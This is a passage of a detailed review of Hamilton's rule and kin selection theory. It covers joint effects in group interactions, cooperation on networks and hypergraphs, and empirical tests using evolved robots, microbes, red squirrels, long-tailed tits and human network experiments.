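Weak selection here means that payoffs have small effects on fitness, so the joint effects of several individuals remain in the condition. If selection is weak because traits differ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the joint effect of $m$ individuals is proportional to $\varepsilon^m$. To first order, only the effects of single individuals then matter, and the condition reduces to a sum of individual inclusive fitness effects.

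A population of 20 has more than a million subsets, but in practice we need to sum only over those whose members have a joint effect on someone.

### Siblings who save a sibling

Allen's team applies the condition to a game they call the Collective Action Dilemma. Each of $m$ individuals can contribute at a cost of $c/m$, and a target gains $b$ if they all do. In a large well-mixed population where each individual has one gene copy, selection favours helping one of the $m$ individuals only if $b > mc$, and never favours helping anyone else.

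For full siblings with two gene copies each, a contributor's relatedness to itself is ½ on this scale, and a set's relatedness to a sibling outside it is ¼, however large the set. The condition is therefore $\tfrac14 b > \tfrac12 c$, or

$$b > 2c.$$

Two siblings would give their lives to save four others, and three to save six.

The condition stays the same if a few helpers can provide part of the benefit, and it does not depend on whether helping is dominant or recessive. Let $B(x)$ be the average benefit to a target when the allele has frequency $x$. The benefit contributes to selection in proportion to $x(1-x)B'(x)$, and a drifting population spends time at frequency $x$ in proportion to $1/[x(1-x)]$. The product of the two is $B'(x)$, and integrating it from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$ gives $B(1) - B(0) = b$, whatever the shape of $B$ in between.

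Intermediate benefits affect whether helping can get started. Suppose two siblings can help a third and the allele for helping is dominant. When rare, the allele increases only if $b > 4c$ if both siblings must help, but $b > 2c$ is enough if one helper alone provides half the benefit. This kind of difference explains why Garay, Csiszár and Móri (2023) found a more complicated condition. As Allen, Khwaja and colleagues (2023) point out in the preprint of their paper, Garay and colleagues asked whether a population of helpers could resist rare non-helpers instead of comparing fixation probabilities.

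Dominance also matters less in two-player sibling games when one compares fixation probabilities. In this report's notation, the condition for full siblings is $\tfrac12 b + wd > c$, where $w$ is 17/24 if helping is recessive, 18/24 if intermediate and 19/24 if dominant.

Selection favours helping more easily if individuals incur the cost only when enough others are willing to help, as bacteria can do by sensing how many neighbours are ready to act. Without dominance, the benefit must then exceed 1.5 times the total cost for two siblings, 1.13 times for five, and only the total cost itself for very large sets.

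### Groups on a network

On networks with death-birth updating, a target competes with individuals two steps away. A set of participants can therefore gain from helping a target only if the set is more related to the target than to those competitors.

In a group of four or more neighbours on a very large ring, selection favours helping the individual at either end of the group if $b > 2c$, and helping either neighbour of that individual if $b > 4c$. It does not favour helping anyone else. The competitors of a target deep inside the group are also members, so helping that target only takes places from other members. The group is about equally related to a target far outside it and to that target's competitors.

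A windmill network has a central hub and many "blades", each a pair of individuals linked to each other and to the hub. When the number of blades $n$ is large, selection favours a blade helping the hub if $nb > 7c$. With 700 blades, the benefit need only exceed a hundredth of the cost, because the hub's offspring fill so many places. Helping a member of the blade itself requires $b > 1.37c$.

Selection can also favour harm by one blade to a member of another, if the victim loses more than 14 times what the harm costs the attackers. When the victim's blade-mate dies, only the victim and the hub compete to fill the vacant place. Weakening the victim therefore helps the hub, which is more closely related to the attackers than the victim is.

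Allen and colleagues looked for the same patterns in 50 random networks of 16 individuals, made by scattering points in a square and linking neighbours. They divided the networks into 298 local groups. Selection favoured help to 86% of targets inside a group more readily than in a well-mixed population of 16. The other 14% tended to be far from the group's edge. Outside the group, selection could favour help to 17% of targets, nearly all of them immediate neighbours. For 68% of outside targets, it favoured harm more readily than in the well-mixed population, where harm is favoured only if the victim loses more than 15 times the cost.

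The evidence from real animals is only suggestive. Sociable weavers, African birds that share huge nests, concentrate their maintenance near their own chambers, as the model predicts. But a bird also benefits directly from maintaining the part of the nest it lives in.

### When a set and its members pull in different directions

Suppose four individuals, $g$, $h$, $i$ and $j$, stand next to each other on a ring of eight. Relatedness to $j$ is:

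| Actor | Relatedness to $j$ |
|---|---|
| $i$ alone | 1/3 |
| $h$ alone | −1/7 |
| $g$ alone | −3/7 |
| $h$ and $i$ together | 2/21 |
| $g$ and $h$ together | −2/7 |
| All three together | −5/84 |

When $i$ carries the allele, $j$ carries it 75% of the time, which is above the population average of 62.5%. When $g$, $h$ and $i$ all carry it, the allele is usually common already, so the population average is 71%, and $j$ carries it only 67% of the time. Selection can therefore favour $i$ helping $j$, but a joint effect of $g$, $h$ and $i$ on $j$ favours the allele only if it harms $j$.

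Suppose that each individual's help adds 1 unit to the fitness of the neighbour on its right, and that three helpers in a row add a further 6 units to the next individual. Helping does not directly reduce the helper's fitness, but each gain to one individual lowers everyone else's fitness equally. The individual effect contributes $1/3 = 0.33$ and the joint effect contributes $-6 \times 5/84 = -0.36$. The total is slightly negative, so selection acts against the allele, although it would favour the allele if only the individual effect were present.

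One allele can affect individuals and many overlapping sets at once, and selection depends on the sum of these effects. There is therefore no reason to expect any individual or set to act as if it were maximising its inclusive fitness. Allen's team proves that weak selection favours such behaviour in one special case, where mutations change the actions of only one kind of set and not those of its members or of any other set. They call this assumption unrealistic. With three or more alleles, selection may cycle, so that nothing is maximised.

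The framework offers an answer to Allen and Nowak's objection that an individual has no inclusive fitness when effects do not add, because it assigns each joint effect to the set that produces it. In *New paper*, a message to colleagues, Allen (2024) acknowledged that many people find it useful to think about individual actors, and did not expect everyone to accept his alternative. The framework's drawback is that biologists liked inclusive fitness partly because an individual controls its own behaviour, and a set of three neighbours on a ring usually has no such control.

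### Public goods between relatives

Pairwise relatedness is enough to analyze group interactions if mutants differ only slightly from everyone else. *Relatedness and synergies of kind and scale in the evolution of helping* (Peña, Nöldeke and Lehmann, 2019) uses this assumption to study games in which $n$ players can each contribute at a cost $c$. The first contribution gives every player $b$, and each further one gives $\lambda$ times as much as the one before. Returns diminish if $\lambda < 1$ and increase if $\lambda > 1$.

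If $k$ others contribute, one more contribution gives each player $b\lambda^k$. The contributor counts its own share in full and the other $n - 1$ shares at $\kappa$, which is relatedness already corrected for local competition. The extra contribution is therefore worthwhile if

$$[\,1 + \kappa(n-1)\,]\,b\lambda^k > c.$$

Relatedness has the same effect as dividing the cost by $1 + \kappa(n-1)$. For five players who each contribute with some probability, the outcomes are:

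| | $\kappa = 0$ | $\kappa = \tfrac14$ |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns ($\lambda = \tfrac12$, $c = 0.5b$) | Settles at 32% | Settles at 59% |
| Increasing returns ($\lambda = 2$, $c = 4b$) | Spreads only if it starts above 41% | Spreads only if it starts above 19% |

With diminishing returns, some contribution persists even among strangers, because the first contributors gain more than they give up. *Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies* (2022) suggests that most real-life public goods are nonlinear, and that people who learn to cooperate with them may carry the habit into laboratory games where it doesn't benefit them.

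A different pattern can appear when only those who do not help can benefit. Some *Salmonella* cells, for example, sacrifice themselves to inflame the host's gut, which removes competitors of the surviving cells. The inflammation rises more than proportionally with the cells' effort. Suppose $n = 5$, $\kappa = \tfrac12$, $\lambda = 4$ and $c = 4b$. Helping then disappears if its probability starts below about 15%, but settles at about 47% if it starts higher. Two-player games between relatives can't produce both a minimum starting level and a stable mixture, because with two players the advantage of helping changes linearly as helping becomes more common, so it can change sign only once.

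### Group games on hypergraphs and uneven networks

A hypergraph is a network whose links, called hyperedges, can join more than two individuals. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* considers large populations in which everyone belongs to $k$ groups of equal size, under death-birth updating and weak selection. If a cooperator loses $c$ in each group and gives $b$ to every other member, selection favours cooperation when $b/c > k$, whatever the group size. The rule is the same as for ordinary networks because the payoffs are additive.

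In a public goods game, members share the benefit equally, including with the contributor. Let $b$ now be the total benefit from the first contribution, and let each further contribution again be worth $\lambda$ times the last. If every additional contribution is worth the same, the threshold for groups of $\ell$ is

$$\frac bc > \frac{\ell k}{k+1}.$$

For groups of three, the thresholds at which $\rho_C$ exceeds $1/N$ are:

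| Value of each further contribution | Two groups each | Very many groups each |
|---|---|---|
| Half the last ($\lambda = \tfrac12$) | 3.22 | 4.24 |
| The same ($\lambda = 1$) | 2 | 3 |
| Twice the last ($\lambda = 2$) | 0.93 | 1.64 |

Cooperation is easier when individuals belong to fewer groups, because cooperators meet each other more often. The choice of criterion matters again when payoffs are not additive. With $\lambda = 2$ and very many groups, $\rho_C$ exceeds $\rho_D$ when $b/c$ is above 1.29, because comparing the two gives more weight to the later stages, when most individuals cooperate. The method is approximate, but its predictions matched simulations of 95 individuals. *Evolutionary game on any hypergraph* (2024) gives conditions for public goods games on hypergraphs of any shape.

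An ordinary network can also support group games if each individual hosts one for itself and its neighbours. *Public goods games on any population structure* derives how large $R$, the factor by which contributions are multiplied before being shared out, must be for cooperation to succeed. On a star, the threshold is 4 under death-birth updating, although no benefit is large enough for cooperation to succeed in the pairwise donation game. A leaf plays two games, its own and the hub's, so contributing costs it $2c$. It gets back $Rc/2$ from its own two-player game. Its contribution to the hub's game benefits all the leaves equally, so it gains no advantage over them there. Contributing therefore gives it an advantage if $Rc/2 > 2c$, which means $R > 4$.

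On a star, cooperation succeeds only when it is directly profitable, because at the threshold of $R = 4$ a leaf recovers its whole cost from its own game. Joined stars better demonstrate the effect of structure. With two linked hubs and many leaves on each, the threshold falls to $R = 1.82$, at which a leaf recovers less than half its cost.

The strength of links matters in both kinds of game. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, make each link's strength inversely proportional to the product of its two ends' numbers of neighbours. This strengthens links between poorly connected individuals and weakens those between hubs. On the path of four, it makes the outer links twice as strong as the middle one. The exact thresholds, from coalescence times, are:

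| Path of four | Equal links | Links weighted by neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Donation game, $b/c$ | 4 | 2.25 |
| Public goods game, $R$ | 2.55 | 1.84 |

Wang's team found that this weighting generally helped cooperation across 30,000 random networks and 13 real ones, and that uneven networks could then support cooperation better than even ones. The team's formulas are easier to apply to large networks than the exact method, but assume that neighbours' strategies are uncorrelated.

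The way individuals copy one another can matter as much as the network. *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) models individuals who first choose one of their groups and then choose someone in it to copy. Cooperation did best when they chose a successful group and copied a random member. Cooperators make their groups successful, and when copying within the group is random, contributing doesn't put them at a disadvantage to the defectors in it. When individuals instead chose a group at random and compared payoffs only within it, the threshold in a large population was close to the point where a contribution returns its full value to the contributor. Under the rules that favour successful groups, overlap between groups lowered the threshold.

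## Testing the rule with robots, microbes, animals and people

A test of Hamilton's rule needs values of $r$, $b$ and $c$ that do not depend on whether the behaviour spread. Researchers either set these values, as in a simulation, or measure them separately, and then use them to predict the direction of selection. The regression version of the rule cannot be tested this way because its fitted costs and benefits always agree with the change that occurred, so its prediction cannot fail.

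The most demanding tests vary both $r$ and $c/b$ and check whether helping starts to spread where $r$ passes $c/b$. Many studies vary only $r$ and find more helping among closer relatives. This is evidence that relatedness matters, but it fits other rules, such as $r^2b > c$, equally well.

Field biologists usually start from a behaviour that animals already show. According to van Veelen, selection presumably favours the behaviour, and the biologists count the rule as confirmed if their estimates give $rb > c$. Such a study would be much more informative if it also recorded animals that could have helped but did not.

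### Robots that share food

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated groups of eight small wheeled robots that pushed food items to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep the reward, worth $c$, or share it, in which case the other seven robots each received $b/7$ and it received nothing. Each robot had 33 genes that set the connections of a small neural network, which controlled how the robot moved and whether it shared.

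The experimenters set relatedness by cloning. In a group of seven clones and one outsider, two robots picked at random are identical three quarters of the time, so $r$ is about 0.75. Other mixtures gave values of about 0, 0.25, 0.54 and 1. The five values of $r$, combined with five cost-to-benefit ratios, made 25 treatments. Each treatment had 20 separate populations of 1,600 robots, which evolved for 500 generations.

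Sharing became common in every treatment where $r$ was greater than $c/b$, and rare in every treatment where it was smaller. Where the two were equal, average sharing stayed near its starting level of one half, but the variation between populations was more than ten times as large as in the other treatments, as expected if selection was neutral.

In Waibel and colleagues' simulation, the score that determined a robot's reproduction was the value of the items it kept plus its share of what others gave. They call this score "inclusive fitness", but it is neighbour-modulated fitness. It does not include $r$, so the rule was not built into the simulation and the robots could have violated it.

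Hamilton's rule predicted the outcome even though the robots' genetics was far from the simple case that theorists usually assume. In two treatments, Waibel and colleagues gave 4,000 robots one mutation each. More than 40% of these mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by over a quarter. Of the mutations that significantly altered sharing, 54 of 140 in one treatment and 189 of 432 in the other also altered foraging. In nearly 60% of cases, a mutation's effect depended on which other mutation the robot carried.

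The robot experiment is good evidence that Hamilton's rule can hold even when the genetics are complicated. It is weaker evidence about strong selection, because the experimenters rebuilt the groups by cloning in every generation, so selection could not distort relatedness. The experiment also left out synergy and local competition, the two conditions most likely to cause problems for the rule, because payoffs were additive by design and robots competed for reproduction across the whole population.

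In the quantitative test of Hamilton's rule, robots chose between keeping and sharing, although *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* credits the confirmation to an experiment in which they chose between small items and large ones that took several robots to push. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots worked in pairs of either clones or strangers. Clones evolved high levels of helping in ten runs, and strangers evolved to avoid helping. Because relatedness was always either 0 or 1, that experiment could test the direction of its effect on helping but not the threshold that the rule predicts.

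### Bacteria and yeast

Experimenters can set relatedness in living populations of microbes. If each test tube starts with $M$ cells drawn at random from a large mixed culture, two cells later picked from the same tube descend from the same founder with probability about $1/M$. Relatedness within tubes, counting a cell's relatedness to itself, is then $1/M$. Costs and benefits are harder to set, because microbes' effects on one another's growth are often not additive.

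Damore and Gore (2011), in *Understanding microbial cooperation*, explain this with budding yeast. The yeast breaks down sucrose with an enzyme that works outside the main body of the cell, and about 99% of the resulting glucose drifts away to other cells. If growth were proportional to glucose, producers of the enzyme would either always beat non-producers or always lose to them. But in the experiments growth rose roughly as glucose to the power 0.15, so the first bit of glucose helps far more than later ones. When a fraction $x$ of cells are producers, growth rates on a scale from 0 to 1 are

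$$(0.01 + 0.99x)^{0.15} - c \quad\text{for producers}, \qquad (0.99x)^{0.15} \quad\text{for non-producers}.$$

Before subtracting the cost, a cell gains 0.50 by producing when no other cell does, but only 0.0015 when all the others do. Both types therefore persist if the cost is between these values. With a cost of 0.02, producers settle at about 4% of the population, even in a well-mixed flask where $r = 0$.

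The net cost of production, measured in a culture full of producers, would be about 0.0185. With that cost and $r = 0$, Hamilton's rule would wrongly predict that producers disappear. They persist because a rare producer benefits directly from its own glucose, so its net cost is negative.

Exponential growth creates a similar problem even when effects on growth rates add. Suppose producing lowers a cell's growth rate by 0.1 per hour and having a producer as a partner raises it by 0.3. After one hour, two producers each have 1.22 times as many descendants as a cell with neither effect, close to the 1.25 expected from adding the separate effects on descendant number. After ten hours they have 7.4 times as many, but adding would give 19.5. The synergy $d$ changes from −0.03 to −12 even though the cells interact in the same way throughout.

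Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2010), in *Cooperation and Hamilton's rule in a simple synthetic microbial system*, engineered the bacterium *Escherichia coli* so that producers release a molecule that switches on antibiotic resistance in the cells around them. Making the molecule reduces the producers' fitness, and non-producers benefit from it too. The benefit was not proportional to the share of producers, so no single value of $b$ described the system.

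jeff smith (who spells his name in lower case), Van Dyken and Zee published a related study in the same year, *A generalization of Hamilton's rule for the evolution of microbial cooperation*. They used *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium whose starving cells gather into mounds called fruiting bodies. Some of the cells become spores there, but most die. The experimenters mixed a cooperating strain with a cheating one in different proportions and measured how well each formed spores. They then fitted curves to the results and used the coefficients in an extended rule. It has extra terms for synergy and for details of how the strains are grouped that $r$ leaves out.

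The fitted curves imply that either strain could invade a population of the other, even without population structure. Van Veelen considers this experiment the closest anyone had come to a proper empirical test, but argues that most of the non-additivity comes from counting offspring instead of comparing growth rates, as in the ten-hour example. Van Veelen also objects that the experimenters chose the mixtures and then used them to describe the population's structure, so they did not observe how the strains group in nature.

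The second criticism, that the study had no natural population structure, is more serious. The first matters less because, if groups grow separately for hours before they mix, the number of descendants determines each strain's share of the next generation, so that kind of non-additivity matters however it arises. But without a natural population structure, the study could show what would happen under various groupings but couldn't test whether the rule correctly predicts actual outcomes. Damore and Gore call the extended rule "a major step forward", though it can't handle several competing strains or effects that change with density or time. They prefer to model the biology of each system directly.

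They also warn against estimating relatedness in microbes from neutral genetic markers. That method assumes weak selection, but selection is strong when a cell that can't break down the only available sugar starves.

### Squirrels that adopt orphans

Bourke (2014), in *Hamilton's rule and the causes of social evolution*, reviews field studies that quantify Hamilton's rule. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, note that he found only twelve studies with the genetic and demographic data needed to test the rule explicitly in a natural population. Of the twelve, three involved vertebrates and four reported violations, which van Veelen considers spurious.

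North American red squirrels are an unusually clear test case because adults live alone on territories and hardly interact except to chase each other away, so an adopting female gains no helper or ally. Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues (2010), in *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels*, found five adoptions among 2,230 litters over 19 years in the Yukon. All five females adopted relatives, although in every case at least one unrelated female nearby could have adopted the orphan instead. If adopters had been drawn at random from the available females, all five would have been relatives about 1% of the time. In 29 other cases, a mother died with a possible adopter nearby and nobody adopted. A relative was among the possible adopters in only two of those cases.

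The benefit $b$ is the orphan's chance of surviving to the next spring in its new litter. The cost $c$ is the expected number of the adopter's own young that die because of the extra mouth, multiplied by her relatedness to them of ½. Working back from the published totals gives these values:

| Adopter's own litter | $b$ | $c$ | $r$ needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0 | Above 0 | Two adoptions, $r$ at least 0.125 and 0.25 |
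| 2 | 0.28 | 0.035 | 0.124 | Two adoptions, $r$ at least 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.053 | 0.21 | Two refusals, $r$ at least 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.070 | 0.33 | One adoption, $r$ at least 0.25, or 0.37 from genetic markers |

All seven cases fit the rule, but several fit only narrowly. The two females with litters of two gained 0.0002 each, far less than the uncertainty in $b$ and $c$. The adoption into a litter of four fits only with the marker estimate of 0.37, which has a standard error of 0.16. With the pedigree's minimum of 0.25, the adopter would have lost by adopting. The two refusals are also uncertain, because the pedigree included only maternal links. If those females were also related to the orphans through a father, $r$ could have been above 0.21, and the rule would have predicted adoption.

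The two females who had lost their own litters would have gained more by adopting two orphans than one, according to the same calculation. Each adopted only one, although Gorrell and colleagues think others were probably available.

The study is strong evidence that squirrels adopt relatives and not strangers, but much weaker evidence that they adopt at the point where $rb$ passes $c$. The comparison with strangers matters because adoption in other species may have nothing to do with kinship. *Adoption in Eastern Grey Kangaroos* reports a rate of 3%, more than ten times the squirrels' rate. The adopting kangaroos were not close relatives of the young, and adoption did not improve the young's survival. The kangaroo paper attributes adoption to mothers failing to recognise their own offspring.

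### Birds that help at the nest

Long-tailed tits are small birds that rarely live more than a few years. Predators destroy most of their nests, and some birds that lose their nests too late in the season to breed again help feed another pair's chicks. Hatchwell and colleagues studied a population near Sheffield from 1994 and estimated all three terms of Hamilton's rule.

Average relatedness was 0.16 between a helper and the brood, and 0.20 between a helper and the father. Each helper raised a male fledgling's chance of joining the breeding population by 6.2 percentage points. With 8.9 fledglings per brood, 53% of them male, each helper added $8.9 \times 0.53 \times 0.062 = 0.29$ male recruits. The study counted males because most females leave the area. Helpers also let fathers work less, which improved the fathers' survival and added about 0.006 to their later reproduction.

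Weighted by relatedness, the total benefit is $0.16 \times 0.29 + 0.20 \times 0.006 = 0.048$. A breeding pair produces 0.26 male recruits in an average year, and a male's relatedness to his own brood is about 0.48, so surviving to breed next year is worth about 0.125 to a male helper. Counting only that year, helping would reduce a male's inclusive fitness only if it lowered his chance of survival by more than $0.048/0.125$, or 38 percentage points. At the lower end of the confidence interval for the effect on recruits, the threshold is 15 points. Hatchwell and colleagues found that helpers survive less well, but concluded that the benefits outweigh the costs.

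This test is firmer than the squirrel study because it uses data from hundreds of birds. The effect of helpers was also roughly proportional to their number, which supports treating the benefit as additive. However, helpers were not assigned to nests at random. If they tend to join pairs whose chicks would have done well anyway, the estimate of $b$ is too high. A substantial minority of helpers also assist non-relatives, for whom $rb$ is zero. The average across all helpers can satisfy the rule without explaining why those birds help.

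Van Veelen points out that Wang and Lu's 2018 study of helping in birds could not have revealed a violation of Hamilton's rule caused by synergy between actor and recipient. The breeders who receive help are not choosing whether to help at a nest, so the cost and benefit can't depend on their choice.

### People on fixed networks

Experiments with people test the network version of the rule, in which selection favours cooperation when $b/c > k$. In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak and colleagues arranged players in a ring and linked each one to $k$ neighbours. Each round, a player either paid $c$ per neighbour to give each of them $b$, or did nothing. The experimenters varied both $k$ and $b/c$. Cooperation stayed high when $b/c > k$, but declined when $b/c \le k$ or when the experimenters kept shuffling the players' positions.

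This is a real test of the threshold, with payoffs and neighbours set in advance. However, $k$ is the threshold for a very large population. For 20 people with four neighbours each, the exact formula gives a threshold of 6 rather than 4. The theory also concerns whether a rare cooperator can take over, whereas the experiment tested whether cooperation would last in groups where many people cooperated from the start.

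Two years earlier, *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reported a larger experiment that found no effect of structure. Its 1,229 participants played on either a square lattice, with four neighbours each, or a network where some players had many more neighbours than others. Cooperation reached the same level on both, similar to the level in unstructured groups.

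Low payoffs would not explain the result under weak selection and death-birth updating, because cooperation should then have been favoured on the lattice. Two cooperators got 7 each, a defector got 10 from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector got 0. The structure coefficient $\sigma$ is about 5/3 on a large lattice, which gives $\tfrac53 \times 7 = 11.7$ for cooperation against 10 for defection. The payoffs seem too low only if one treats this as a donation game with $b = 10$ and $c = 3$, where the ratio of 3.3 is below the lattice's threshold of about 4. In that game a cooperator facing a defector would lose 3, but here it lost nothing.

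A better explanation is that people did not update as the model assumes. In death-birth updating, players copy neighbours who earn more. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that their players responded to their neighbours' actions, not their earnings. A player was more likely to cooperate after a round in which many neighbours had cooperated, especially if the player had cooperated too. Earnings then have no direct influence on which strategy spreads, so a threshold derived by assuming that players copy higher earners need not apply.

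This also makes the agreement in the 2014 experiment harder to interpret. People who return their neighbours' cooperation might keep cooperating when the benefit is large and they have few neighbours, even if they don't copy successful neighbours. To test the mechanism as well as the threshold, experimenters would need to show players their neighbours' earnings and check whether those earnings predict which neighbours they copy.

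### Common faults

*Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits* (2026) describes an evolution experiment in which *Myxococcus* variants able to form fruiting bodies evolved in a treatment with a 1% bottleneck. Since most cells die in making a fruiting body, the researchers reasoned that the cost must have fallen, and they built a model to investigate this. The model left out a stage of the experiment in which the bacteria ate prey. A model can show that a lower cost would be enough to explain the result, but not that the cost was in fact lower. That would require measuring the cost in the evolved strains and their ancestor.

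Other studies measure relatedness but not benefit or cost. *A Leopard Cub (Panthera pardus kotiya) Adopted by Kin and Non‐Kin Leopardesses* (2025) attributes a female's adoption of her two nephews to kin altruism. With $r = \tfrac14$, Hamilton's rule requires the cubs to gain more than four times what she lost, but the study describes her cost only as extra effort to find food. An unrelated female also adopted a cub, so kinship can't be the whole explanation.

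Relatedness alone is more useful in comparisons of many species, where differences in cost and benefit may average out. Simonet and McNally (2021) found that relatedness predicts how many genes for cooperation bacteria have across the diverse species of the human gut (*Kin selection explains the evolution of cooperation in the gut microbiota*). The result supports a general prediction of Hamilton's theory but does not identify the threshold above which selection favours cooperation in any one species.

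Relatedness within a species can also stop mattering when other species share the benefit. *No effect of intraspecific relatedness on public goods cooperation* reports on bacteria in copper-contaminated compost, where siderophores help cells of many species. When the bacteria were alone, those that didn't produce siderophores grew much faster in groups of low relatedness, where they could exploit producers. When the natural community was present, relatedness had no detectable effect on the non-producers' growth.

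Many tests also ignore local competition, which may be why relatedness did not predict fighting in fig wasps. In *The path to re-evolve cooperation is constrained in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, the experimenters varied relatedness by changing the spatial structure of the bacteria's habitat, and $c/b$ by changing the scarcity of iron. They stated their predictions clearly, but spatial structure keeps both relatives and competitors close together, so it changes more than $r$. The squirrel study has a related gap, because an adopted juvenile that survives needs a territory and might take one from the adopter's own offspring. This matters less for long-tailed tits, which do not defend territories.

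Measuring fitness over a short period can even reverse the result of a test. The squirrel study counted young alive the following spring, partly because earlier work had found no effect of a female's breeding history on her later breeding success. Short-term measures can be more misleading in microbes. *Interactions mediated by a public good transiently increase cooperativity* measured the cost and benefit of a siderophore in *Pseudomonas putida*, then modelled and grew many separate groups. Groups with more producers grew faster at first, which raised the producers' share of the whole population. But this rise was temporary. As the siderophore accumulated, its benefit shrank, reaching zero once iron no longer limited growth.

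For example, suppose two groups start with 100 cells each, one with 90% producers and the other with 10%. Early on, the first group grows almost tenfold while the second only doubles, and producers grow 5% less than non-producers in both. Producers then make up 76% of all cells, compared with 50% at the start. By the time the second group catches up in size, producers have fallen to 85% of the first group and 7% of the second, which is 46% of all cells. An experimenter who stopped at the early count would have concluded that selection favours producers.
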